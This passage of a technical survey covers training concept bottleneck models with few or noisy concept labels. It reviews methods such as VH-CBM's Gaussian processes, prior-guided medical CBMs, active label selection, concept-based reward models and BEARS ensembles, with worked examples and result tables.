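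The next table compares plain CLIP with the adjusted model. RIVAL is a set of photographs with 18 visual attributes, and the accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 (30% of labels) | 24.4 → 63.5 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| AwA2 | 10 (1.4%) | 49.0 → 81.1 | 90.1 → 93.2 |
| RIVAL | 8 (0.1%) | 58.9 → 77.5 | 95.6 → 98.5 |

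The improvement is large, but the concept accuracies are hard to interpret. On CUB, always answering "absent" would give an ordinary accuracy far above 24%, so either the cut-off was badly placed or the researchers measured something else. The concept loss also rescales the scores to add up to 1 across all concepts, so the model learns which concepts fit a photograph better than others but doesn't produce a probability for each one.

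On AwA2, Selvaraj and colleagues used ten labelled photographs per class, although one would have been enough because its labels could be copied to every other photograph in the class. A test on blood cells is closer to a real labelling problem. With half of the labels, the method raised accuracy on 31 cell attributes from 42.6% to 64.2%, just below the 66.1% of an ordinary network that predicts the attributes directly.

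The contrastive loss can also do harm when a concept varies within a class. On CUB, it cut the typical variation of a concept score within a species from 0.19 to 0.08. The researchers count this as an improvement, but some of that variation may have been real.

Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) also work on aligning CLIP's concepts in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*. They point out that the usual cross-entropy loss treats each concept separately, so it ignores that some concepts exclude each other, as different colours of the same wing often do. Their model computes a separate image embedding for each concept and learns from comparisons between concept scores.

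### Keeping the embeddings and dropping the labels

A VLM can represent a concept well and still label it badly. For example, photographs of red bellies may lie close together in CLIP's embedding space even if the vector for the words "red belly" points in a different direction. *Concepts Worth Having*, published in May 2026, builds its main model, VH-CBM (Vision-plus-Human-guided CBM), on this idea. VH-CBM takes image embeddings from a frozen pretrained encoder, which training does not change, and learns the concepts from expert labels on a few hundred images, without using the VLM's own concept labels.

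For each concept, VH-CBM fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Each function gives every embedding a score for the concept. Before there are any labels, a wide range of functions is plausible. Labels make the functions that fit them more probable. For a new photograph, the prediction is the average score over these functions, and the uncertainty is the spread of the scores.

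A kernel determines how much a label on one photograph affects the prediction for another. VH-CBM uses

K(z, z′) = α² · exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

where z and z′ are the two embeddings, α sets how much the scores vary, and ρ, called the length scale, sets how quickly the influence of a label fades with distance. Training adjusts both. At a distance of ρ, the kernel is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is only 1%.

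If the n labels were plain numbers s with noise variance ν, the prediction at z would be

mean = m + kᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹(s − m)

variance = α² − kᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹k

Here m is the expected score without labels, k lists the kernel values between z and each labelled photograph, and K contains the kernel values between every pair of labelled photographs. Suppose m is 0, α is 1, and the only labelled photograph has a score of 2 with no noise. At a distance of ρ, the predicted score is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. At 3ρ, it is 0.02 with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, about the same as with no labels.

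Concept labels are categories, so VH-CBM first converts them to numbers. It uses a method that *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) had already applied to concepts. Each possible answer starts with a small count, and each label adds to the count for its answer. The Gaussian processes then predict the logarithms of these counts, with a small correction. With the settings in that paper, a "present" label becomes a target of 1.54 for "present" and −3.50 for "absent". The difference of about 5 corresponds to a 99.4% probability of "present".

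This approach can distinguish a vague concept from a lack of labels. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and asking more people doesn't make the answer clearer. Someone who has seen only one example of an unfamiliar kind of object may also be 60% sure that an olive belongs to it, but more examples would help. When Wang and colleagues gave positive examples the wrong label half the time, their Gaussian process settled on probabilities around 0.5, whereas a group of 100 linear probes gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more labels.

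For a concept with several possible values, such as colour, VH-CBM fits one process per value. It combines their scores s(z) with a learned matrix A and turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(colour = j) = E[softmax(Aᵀs(z))ⱼ]

where E is the average over the plausible functions. Evidence that an object is red therefore lowers the probability that it is blue.

Finally, a linear layer predicts the task label from the concept scores. It trains on every image, since only the concept labels are scarce. Classifying a new image also requires running the encoder and the Gaussian processes. Each time the researchers added labels, fitting the processes took about 45 minutes for CUB and two minutes for Derma on one A100 graphics card.

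### Results with 340 labelled images

The researchers tested VH-CBM with embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv3, an image model trained without text (not the detector Grounding DINO). The table shows results with concept labels on 340 random images, which is 0.7 to 7% of the training set, depending on the dataset. (Another version chose its labels by uncertainty.) Each cell gives the concept macro F1 and the DCI disentanglement score, where higher is better, and the calibration error, where lower is better.

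| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, all labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.38 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.28 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.75 / 0.32 |
| CBM, 340 images | 0.77 / 0.63 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.37 / 0.32 |
| LaBo | 0.56 / 0.28 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.19 / 0.80 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 / 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.19 / 0.21 |
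| VLG-CBM | 0.54 / 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.54 / 0.22 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.02 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.61 / 0.23 |
| VH-CBM, CLIP | 0.89 / 0.76 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.64 / 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.81 / 0.54 / 0.02 |
| VH-CBM, DINOv3 | 0.91 / 0.76 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.42 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.68 / 0.02 |

On all four datasets, VH-CBM had a higher concept F1 than every method that relied on a VLM's labels. It also beat the plain CBM trained on the same number of labelled images. Calibration improved most, with an error of at most 0.05, while most other models had 0.2 or more. Disentanglement improved less consistently. With CLIP embeddings, VH-CBM's DCI score was lower than VLG-CBM's on CUB and slightly lower than the partly labelled CBM's on CelebA.

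With DINOv3, VH-CBM had a higher concept F1 on Derma and CUB than the CBM with all the labels. The CBMs used ResNet18, a small and older image network, so the comparison also reflects the quality of the embeddings and doesn't show that 340 labelled images are more useful than thousands. The same applies to species recognition on CUB, where the F1 was 0.89 for VH-CBM with DINOv3 and 0.69 for the fully labelled CBM.

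Labelling 340 images also takes more work on CUB than on Shapes3d, and it yields fewer examples of some concepts. Shapes3d has five concepts with 42 possible values in total, so a labeller makes 1,700 choices, and each of the ten object colours appears in about 34 labelled images. On CUB, 340 photographs need 38,080 labels, and a concept present in 2% of them still has only about seven positive examples.

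The Derma results provide little evidence about interpretability. The dataset's seven "concepts" are types of skin lesion, exactly one of which applies to each image, and the task is to predict whether the lesion is malignant. The model therefore predicts the lesion type and then classifies that type as malignant or not. A dermatologist would see the predicted type, but not which visible features led to it. The experiment is still a useful test of learning from few labels on images unlike those CLIP was trained on.

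The CUB labels in *Concepts Worth Having* are very probably class-level, though this isn't stated in the paper. It uses 112 concepts, the number that Koh and colleagues kept after their majority vote. Its concept scores are also too high for labels from individual photographs. VH-CBM reached a macro F1 of 0.89, but based on the figures in Saralajew and colleagues' audit, even class-level labels would predict crowdworkers' answers with a macro F1 of only about 0.74.

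If so, the 340 photographs would supply the concepts for about 83% of the species. The researchers did not test a model that recognises the species and looks up its concepts. The CelebA results are better evidence that expert labels can spread through an embedding space, because people of the same gender differ in most attributes.

The experiments also don't measure how correcting a concept affects the prediction, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that the correction improves it. Leakage is possible because the linear layer takes real-valued inputs, but the experiments don't measure it.

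### Adding medical statistics

Doctors often know how common a finding is among malignant and benign tumours, even when nobody has labelled a particular scan. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) used such knowledge to train CBMs on images of breast masses, breast calcifications and lung nodules. Every patient in the training set had a diagnosis, but only some had concept labels for findings such as spiculation, the spiky outline of some tumours.

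Their prior, πᵧ, gives the expected share of cases with diagnosis y (1 for malignant, 0 for benign) that show each finding. The researchers tried a manual prior based on general radiological knowledge and a data prior calculated from the training patients.

The prior affects training in two main ways. For patients without concept labels, a distribution loss compares the model's average prediction for each diagnosis with the expected frequency:

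L_dist = averageᵧ BCE(mean of ĉ over unlabelled cases with diagnosis y, πᵧ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, and ĉ contains the predicted concept probabilities. If 60% of malignant masses are spiculated and a batch contains ten malignant masses, the loss is at its minimum whether the model gives six of them a probability of 1 and the other four 0, or gives all ten 0.6. The loss can therefore correct the overall frequency of a finding, but it doesn't determine which masses have it. Batches also contain only 32 images, so their true frequencies often differ from the prior by chance.

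The prior also sets the starting weights of the linear layer that turns concepts into a diagnosis. The weight for concept k starts at

wₖ = logit P(malignant | finding present) − logit P(malignant | finding absent)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). If 80% of spiculated masses are malignant and 30% of the others are, the weight starts at 2.2. A randomly initialised layer might instead start by treating spiculation as a sign that a mass is benign. A further loss term, which made little difference, discourages the weights from moving far from these values.

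The next table gives the mean concept AUC with labels for 10% of the training patients, at most about 70 per dataset. It also gives the diagnostic AUC of the prior-guided model before and after the researchers replaced its wrong concept predictions with the true labels.

| Images | Concept AUC, standard CBM | Concept AUC, prior-guided CBM | Diagnostic AUC before → after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
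| Breast masses | 0.619 | 0.741 | 0.825 → 0.836 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.650 | 0.787 | 0.767 → 0.801 |
| Lung nodules | 0.597 | 0.642 | 0.764 → 0.903 |

Two VLMs made for medical images, Mammo-CLIP and CT-CLIP, scored around 0.50 when the researchers used them to label the same findings from text descriptions alone. This is no better than guessing, even though both models were trained on scans paired with radiology reports.

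The method used more concept labels than the 10%. The data prior comes from the concept labels of all the training patients, including those that the experiment treats as unlabelled. The researchers also used concept labels on validation patients to set the weight of the distribution loss. Averaged over tests with 0, 5, 10 and 20% of the labels, the manual prior raised the concept AUC from 0.585 to 0.681 for masses, from 0.615 to 0.726 for calcifications and from 0.547 to 0.626 for nodules. These gains are roughly three quarters or more of those from the data prior, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the data prior's label statistics.

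The starting weights mattered most. Without them, the average concept AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.653 for masses and from 0.757 to 0.671 for calcifications. Ma and Gilhuijs suggest that the weights stabilise the link between concepts and diagnosis. However, a more stable link could also raise the concept AUC without teaching the model what the findings look like. If the weight for spiculation is positive, the diagnostic loss pushes the spiculation score up for every malignant mass. Suppose half the masses are malignant, and spiculation appears in 60% of those and 10% of the benign ones. A "spiculation" score that detected only malignancy would then have an AUC of 0.77 for spiculation.

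The effect of correcting concepts fits this explanation for breast masses. Replacing every wrong concept prediction raised the diagnostic AUC by only 0.011, even though the concept AUC was 0.741 and there were many mistakes to correct. For lung nodules, corrections raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.139, so the concepts clearly contribute to the diagnosis there. A leakage score, or a test on benign masses with spiculation, would show how much the model relies on the shortcut.

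### When a linear probe is enough

Before building any of these systems, it is worth fitting a linear probe to the embeddings for each concept. The probe predicts

pⱼ = σ(wⱼ · z + bⱼ)

where the function σ turns a score into a probability, and the weights wⱼ and bias bⱼ come from the expert labels alone. It usually takes seconds to fit. Like VH-CBM, it uses the pretrained model's representation but not its labels.

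A VLM's image embeddings can be useful even when its labels look like guesses. On Derma, the CLIP similarities that LaBo uses had an AUC of 0.57, but VH-CBM reached 0.86 using CLIP's image embeddings and 340 labelled images. The medical VLMs that Ma and Gilhuijs tested may also have useful embeddings. A probe on those embeddings, trained on the same 10% of patients, would be a natural addition to their comparison.

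The probe is often about as accurate as a Gaussian process. Wang and colleagues found that the two had similar AUCs on computer-drawn shapes, and that colour concepts needed as few as ten labelled examples. *Concepts Worth Having* compared the probe with VH-CBM on eight combinations of dataset and embedding, using 340 labelled images. When the images to label were picked at random, VH-CBM had a higher concept F1 in four combinations and the two were close in the rest. VH-CBM led in six when it could choose which images to label, so part of that advantage came from the choice of images. Even then, the probe did as well or slightly better on CelebA and Derma with DINOv3 embeddings.

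The Gaussian process helps most with very few labels. With 40 labelled CUB photographs and CLIP embeddings, VH-CBM's concept F1 was about 11% higher than the next best method's. A probe trained on the same embeddings with all the labels scored about three points higher than VH-CBM with 340 images. A straight boundary is therefore adequate for these concepts, but the probe needs more than a few labels to find it.

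Calibration is the probe's main weakness. With 340 labelled images, its calibration error was 0.02 on Shapes3d and 0.07 on Derma, but 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on CelebA. One likely reason is that Selvaraj and colleagues used a version of CLIP whose embeddings each contain 512 numbers, which is more than the number of labelled images. Some boundary will then almost always separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels are random. Unless training penalises large weights, this pushes the probe's probabilities towards 0 and 1. A stronger penalty, or rescaling the scores on held-out labels, might correct much of this, but the published comparison includes neither.

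A probe is therefore enough when users need only a "present" or "absent" answer, or a ranking of images, and its F1 on held-out labels is acceptable. A Gaussian process is worth the extra computation when people use the probabilities to decide which predictions to check, or when the labelling plan depends on the model's uncertainty. A Gaussian process with the kernel that Wang and colleagues used is an intermediate option. It is a distribution over linear probes, so it keeps the straight boundary and adds an estimate of uncertainty.

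If a probe's AUC stays low even with more labels, trying another encoder is a sensible next step because it needs no new labels. On CUB, switching VH-CBM from CLIP to DINOv3 raised its concept F1 from 0.81 to 0.89 with the same number of labelled photographs.

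## Choosing which examples and concepts to label

In most of the experiments so far, the examples that got concept labels were chosen at random. Active learning uses a partly trained model to choose them instead. People label a small starting set and the model trains on it. An acquisition function then scores every missing label, people supply the labels with the highest scores, and the model trains again. This repeats until the budget runs out or the model predicts the concepts well enough.

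The aim is to avoid collecting labels that barely improve the model. If the model already recognises black wings in nearly every photograph, another label for that concept adds little, and the labeller's time is better used on a concept the model still gets wrong.

A labelling request can cover a row of the concept table, a column or a single cell. A row covers every concept in one example, which suits a radiologist who has to study an X-ray before judging anything in it. A column covers one concept across many examples, which suits quick visual judgements because a worker can scan a page of photographs for red bellies while keeping a single definition in mind. Single cells give the acquisition function the most freedom, but the annotator may have to open another image for each one.

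### Scoring the missing labels

The simplest scores measure how unsure the model is. If it gives a concept probability p, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no label is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The label's variance, p(1 − p), also peaks at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at both ends. Both depend only on how far p is from 0.5, so they rank single cells identically.

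The next table gives a model's probabilities for three concepts in three photographs, with the entropy of each in brackets.

| | Red belly | Curved beak | Striped tail | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.50 (1.00) | 0.90 (0.47) | 0.98 (0.14) | 1.61 |
| Photograph B | 0.70 (0.88) | 0.60 (0.97) | 0.80 (0.72) | 2.57 |
| Photograph C | 0.10 (0.47) | 0.40 (0.97) | 0.95 (0.29) | 1.73 |
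| Column total | 2.35 | 2.41 | 1.15 | |

The most uncertain cell is the red belly in photograph A, the most uncertain row is photograph B, and the most uncertain column is "curved beak". With a budget of three labels, if we chose cells one by one, we would label the belly in A and the beaks in B and C, which have a total entropy of 2.94 bits. Labelling all of photograph B covers 2.57 bits, but the labeller opens one photograph instead of three.

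### Random and active choice in VH-CBM

VH-CBM, the model in *Concepts Worth Having* that fits a Gaussian process to each concept, can select individual image-concept pairs to label. It starts with 40 random, fully labeled images, then adds labels in five rounds. On CelebA, which has 39 concepts per image, the random version adds all 2,340 labels for 60 random images in each round. The active version draws 95 random images per round and labels the 2,340 of their 3,705 image-concept pairs for which the Gaussian processes' predictions are least certain, leaving the other 1,365 unlabeled.

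Drawing a random pool first keeps the label requests from clustering. Several uncertain photographs may lie close together in the embedding space, so labeling one provides most of the information that labeling the others would add. A larger pool allows a more selective choice but can also bring in more uninformative images. The researchers found that small changes in pool size around 95 made little difference.

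Both versions end with the same number of labels, 13,260 on CelebA. The earlier results for VH-CBM with 340 images came from random choice. The next table compares them with results from active choice, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and embeddings | Concept F1, random → active | DCI, random → active |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, CLIP | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.35 → 0.40 |
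| Derma, CLIP | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| CUB, CLIP | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.54 → 0.56 |
| Shapes3d, DINOv3 | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.76 → 0.79 |
| CelebA, DINOv3 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.42 → 0.43 |
| Derma, DINOv3 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.71 |

With CLIP embeddings, active choice raised the concept F1 by one to three points on every dataset. With DINOv3, it lowered the F1 by two to four points on three datasets and made no difference on CUB. The average change over all eight combinations of dataset and embedding is about zero. These final scores don't support the paper's claim that active choice also helps with DINOv3, though the paper does describe random choice as competitive.

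Disentanglement improved in all eight combinations, by one to five points. Some of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but it would be unlikely for all eight to improve by chance. One possible reason for the improvement is that random choice labels every concept on the same images, so the model can easily confuse concepts that happen to occur together in them. Active choice labels each concept on a somewhat different set of images.

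The rule's benefit is also limited because it discards only 37% of the cells it considers. A more selective rule might help more, or it might use the whole labeling budget on a few strange images. *Concepts Worth Having* doesn't test pools much larger than 95.

### Concept labels for preference pairs

A larger effect appears in work on reward models, which score a language model's responses so that further training can favour the better ones. A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people prefer. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, compute the reward from ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

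r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · cₖ(x, y)

where cₖ is the response's score on concept k. The weights wₖ depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a factual question than in a request for a poem. The probability that people prefer y to another response y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

A concept label here compares two responses on one concept, such as which is more helpful. Each query therefore covers one pair of responses and one concept. The model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score on each concept, and the variance of the difference between two responses' scores is the sum of their variances.

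Laguna and colleagues compared four acquisition functions:

- **Random choice** picks cells with equal probability.
- **Concept variance** picks the cells where the predicted difference between the two responses has the highest variance.
- **The influence score** is |Δr − Δr⁽ᵏ⁾| + 0.1 · Var(Δcₖ). Δr is the difference in reward between the responses, and Δr⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same difference after setting concept k to a fixed high or low value. The score favours concepts that could change which response the model prefers, with a small bonus for uncertainty.
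- **Expected information gain** measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model itself. It is the entropy of the average prediction over plausible versions of the model, minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would make the score negative.)

Information gain can distinguish between two cells with the same entropy. Suppose two versions of a model are equally plausible. For one cell, both give a probability of 0.5. For another, one version gives 0.1 and the other 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit. In the first cell, each version also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero, and a label would not favour either version. In the second cell, each version has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits, and a label would favour the version that gave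 it the higher probability.

The experiment used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and requested 320 concept labels per round. Over five runs, concept accuracy rose fastest when labels were chosen by information gain, well ahead of random choice, and the influence score came second. Choosing by variance alone made little difference. One likely reason is that the predicted variance partly reflects ambiguity that no label can resolve. All the methods were about equally accurate at predicting the preferred response.

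In this experiment, GPT-4o, not people, supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues computed the preferences as a weighted sum of the same concept scores. The ten concepts are therefore certain to explain these preferences, but they might not explain those of real users. The researchers show the results as learning curves and don't say how many labels using information gain saved.

The advantage also depended on the embeddings. The main experiment used Llama 2, a language model released before UltraFeedback. With embeddings from the newer Llama 3, additional concept labels brought little or no improvement, regardless of how the program chose them. The researchers suspect that Llama 3 had seen UltraFeedback in training. Alternatively, Llama 3 may be a better language model that represents helpfulness and correctness well enough for a few labels of any kind to suffice. In either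 case, the model would have little left to learn from more labels, so choosing them actively couldn't help much.

### Asking for concepts while the model is in use

The influence score adapts a method with a different purpose. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a CBM that has already been trained and decide which concepts a user should check for the example at hand. For each unchecked concept, they compute

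score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

The uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction. The influence is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted class if the user reveals the concept's value. The cost depends on who can answer. For chest X-rays, the researchers set it at 1 for findings that are very easy to judge, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. They choose the weights α, β and γ using a validation set.

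This saves the user time but doesn't reduce the number of training labels needed. The chest X-ray model, for example, trained on about 179,000 images with labels for all 13 concepts. The method produces a steeper intervention curve than asking about concepts in a fixed order, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The paper's abstract reports 5 to 10% after five answers compared with competitive baselines, while its results section reports 20 to 25% compared with any fixed order.

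The bird experiment also assumes that the user knows more than the photograph shows. In one example, the method selects the colour under the tail as the concept to ask the user about because shadow hides it, while a fixed order selects the shape of the bill, which is clearly visible. The experiment takes the answer from the class table, but a birdwatcher with only the photograph could not have given it.

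A concept worth asking a user about during an intervention is not necessarily worth labeling for training, because an intervention only has to correct one prediction, while a training label is useful if it improves predictions on other examples. This may be why the influence score, despite doing well, fell behind information gain in the experiment on reward models.

### When the model is confidently wrong

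Every score based on uncertainty fails when the model is confident about concepts it gets wrong. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, show how this happens in neuro-symbolic models, where a network predicts the concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer.

Suppose a model looks at dashboard camera images, and the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light will still always stop when it should. If it learns only from the correct actions, nothing in its training favours the right concepts over these wrong ones. This is called a reasoning shortcut. It becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts with a different rule, such as one that lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light.

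During training, a model usually learns one of the possible assignments and becomes confident in it. On a real driving dataset, a standard neuro-symbolic model had an F1 of 72% for the actions but only 34% for the concepts, with a concept calibration error of 84%. Choosing cells by entropy would miss many of those that most need a label, because the model appears certain about them.

BEARS makes this ambiguity visible by training several concept predictors that disagree. It trains them one after another. Member t of the ensemble maximises

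log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ average of p₁ to p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t(c | x))

The first term rewards correct answers to the task. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, so the second term rewards concept predictions that differ from the ensemble's average. The last term discourages overconfidence within each member, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights. The final concept prediction is the average of all members' predictions.

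If one ensemble member labels pedestrians as red lights and another labels red lights as pedestrians, the average prediction for either is split between the two concepts. Predictions for green lights stay certain, since a member that confused them with red lights would choose the wrong action. On the driving data, BEARS lowered the concept calibration error from 84% to 58% without any concept labels. An ordinary ensemble, which isn't designed to find conflicting concepts, lowered it only to 79%.

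Marconato and colleagues used computer-drawn pictures of coloured shapes to test whether the restored uncertainty helps to choose labels. Each example has three pictures of three objects, and the model must decide whether the third picture follows the same pattern as the other two, such as all the objects having the same colour. The patterns still hold if the model swaps red with blue, or even colours with shapes, so there are many shortcuts.

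The model started with labels for 10 red squares. In each round, the program requested the shape and colour of the 10 objects with the highest entropy. After 50 requests, BEARS had a concept accuracy of over 90%. The same model without the ensemble levelled off at around 75%, no better than when the objects were chosen at random. All versions did well on the task itself.

The shapes are a favourable case, because the task was full of shortcuts and each object had only two concepts with three possible values. The ensemble can be uncertain only about alternatives that its members have found, so a mistake they all make stays hidden. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need tuning, because members tend to converge on the same shortcut if these weights are too small. Training time grows with the number of members, which was 5 for the shapes and 20 for the driving data.

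A CBM with few concept labels faces a similar risk if it learns the concepts and the task at the same time. VH-CBM avoids this risk because its Gaussian processes learn only from concept labels.

### Choosing texts for a language model to label

A language model can also be the annotator. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, Yu and Zhao (2026) train a small text classifier on labels from LLaMA-3-70B to avoid the cost of running the language model once the classifier is ready. The budget is the number of tokens the language model processes, and every concept label is weak.

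The language model first generates yes-or-no concepts for the task and the dependencies between them. For a restaurant review, judgements of the food and the service might contribute to an overall impression, which determines whether the review is positive. Each concept has a small predictor that takes as input the text's embedding and the predictions for the concepts it depends on. The predictor for the final label also uses the embedding directly, so this is not a strict bottleneck.

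A query covers a whole text, for which the language model supplies the task label and every concept. This makes sense for such an annotator, because it has to process the full text however many concepts it labels. Three criteria decide which texts to send:

- **Uncertainty** combines the entropies of the individual concepts and the final label.
- **Gradient diversity** looks for texts that would change the predictors in different ways. It treats the model's current best guesses as if they were correct labels, computes the resulting training updates, groups texts with similar updates and takes one from the centre of each group.
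- **Coverage** picks texts so that no unlabelled text has concept predictions very different from those of every labelled or chosen one.

The program prefers texts that meet all three criteria and fills the remaining places from texts that meet at least one.

All three criteria give more weight to concepts with more connections in the graph. The uncertainty score of a text is

E(x) = (Σᵢ wᵢ · Hᵢ(x)ᵖ)^(1/p)

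where Hᵢ is the entropy of concept or label i, wᵢ is its share of all the connections, and the exponent p is at least 1. In the restaurant example, the overall impression has three connections and the food, the service and the final label have one each. The weights are therefore 1/2 for the impression and 1/6 for each of the others. Suppose one review has 1 bit of entropy for the impression and none elsewhere, and another has 0.5 bits for everything. With p = 1, both score 0.5. With p = 2, the first scores 0.71 and the second still 0.5, so a larger p favours texts with one very uncertain and central concept.

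Yu and Zhao tested the method on eight text classification tasks, using a fifth of the tokens needed to label the whole training set with task labels alone. It was 2 to 13 points more accurate than random choice. With the same number of tokens, the best of the existing acquisition functions, which request only task labels, beat random choice by 1 to 10 points, and the method beat the best of them by 0.8 to 2.4 points. This lead is notable because the method also used tokens on concept labels and could therefore label fewer texts.

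It's unclear how much of this lead comes from choosing texts well, because the method also retrains only the predictors responsible for most of the error after each round. In tests with a larger budget, removing this targeted retraining lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 points, while removing any one of the three criteria lowered it by 0.5 to 2.8. The researchers did not isolate the effect by running their model with randomly chosen texts and everything else unchanged. They also measured only the accuracy of the final label, so the results don't show whether the concepts improved.

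### Cold starts and rare concepts

An acquisition function needs a model that is good enough to reveal where it is weak. No such model exists at the start, which is called the cold-start problem. VH-CBM deals with this by first labelling 40 random images. In the test of BEARS, the model could not learn even the task without its 10 labelled squares.

A random start can still miss rare concepts. If crested heads appear in 2% of photographs, there is a 45% chance that none of 40 random photographs shows one. A model trained without any crested heads is likely to give "crested head" a probability near zero for every photograph. The entropy is then also near zero, so the program never requests the labels that would correct the mistake.

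Ranking all cells together by entropy spends most of the budget on common concepts, even when the model is well calibrated, because a prediction of 2% has an entropy of 0.14 bits and a prediction of 20% has 0.72. Reserving a minimum number of labels for each concept prevents this. For rare concepts, it is often better to request the cells with the highest predicted probability than those with the highest entropy, much as Patterson and Hays asked about the attributes most likely to be present. If the model accurately gives its best candidates for "crested head" a probability of 20%, one label in five will be positive, compared with one in 50 if the cells are chosen at random.

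Every round of labelling should include some randomly chosen examples, to catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. For example, a model that has learned to recognise crows may confidently predict black wings for every crow, including the occasional bird with white patches. Selecting examples by any uncertainty score will miss that bird, but a random sample of the model's confident predictions might include it.

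These random labels also give a fair estimate of accuracy. Accuracy measured on actively chosen labels will usually be too low, because those labels come mostly from cells that are difficult for the model.

High uncertainty can also mean that the photograph doesn't show the feature. If a branch hides the tail, the model may be unsure about "striped tail", and a labeller looking at the same photograph can't resolve that. Labellers therefore need a "can't tell" option that leaves the cell blank and stops the program from requesting that label again.

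### The time each request takes

Labelling time depends on the number of images opened as well as the number of labels. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to open and look over a photograph, and 2 seconds to judge each concept. Labelling all 39 CelebA concepts in 60 photographs then takes 98 minutes. VH-CBM's active version requests the same 2,340 labels but spreads them over as many as 95 photographs, which takes up to 110 minutes. If every label came from a different photograph, the work would take more than 14 hours.

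The difference grows when the examples are harder to read. If a radiologist needs five minutes to study a scan before judging any of its findings, the random version takes 6.3 hours and the active one takes 9.2. In 9.2 hours, the radiologist could label every concept in about 90 random scans instead of 60. *Concepts Worth Having* compares the two versions at an equal number of labels, so the small gains it reports with CLIP could disappear if both versions were given equal time.

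When annotators spend most of their time studying the example, it is better to choose whole rows and ask about every concept in them. Choosing individual cells makes more sense when each concept takes effort to judge, for instance when it requires a measurement. For visual concepts that are quick to judge, the program can choose a column and show the most useful photographs for it on one page.

Retraining after each round also takes time, so a labeller can't always wait for the next request. Larger batches mean fewer interruptions, but the scores become out of date as the labeller works through a batch, and the batch is more likely to contain similar examples. A random pool or a diversity criterion is therefore more important with larger batches.

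A team can test an acquisition function before relying on it by simulating the labelling process on a few hundred fully labelled examples. A program hides most of the labels, then reveals them in two separate runs, one in random order and one in the order set by the acquisition function. Comparing concept F1 on separate test examples after equal amounts of estimated labelling time shows whether active selection is worth using for these concepts and embeddings. If the scores are close, random selection is simpler, and its labels can also be used to estimate base rates.

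## Training when some labels are wrong

When a concept is rare, a modest error rate can make most of its "present" labels wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show the concept and errors flip 20% of the labels at random. Twenty of the positives become "absent" and 180 of the negatives become "present". Of the 260 photographs labelled "present", only 80, or 31%, show the concept. The "absent" labels are still 97% correct.

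If π is the concept's base rate and γ the share of labels that flip, the share of "present" labels that are true is

π(1 − γ) / [π(1 − γ) + (1 − π)γ]

| Base rate | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 68% | 50% | 31% | 14% |
| 20% | 83% | 69% | 50% | 27% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, a model with unlimited training data could still learn to recognise the concept. It would predict a probability of 0.8 for photographs that show the concept and 0.2 for the others, so a cut-off of 0.5 would still separate them. Real datasets are small enough for a model to memorise some of the wrong labels, and a rare concept has few correct positive labels to offset them.

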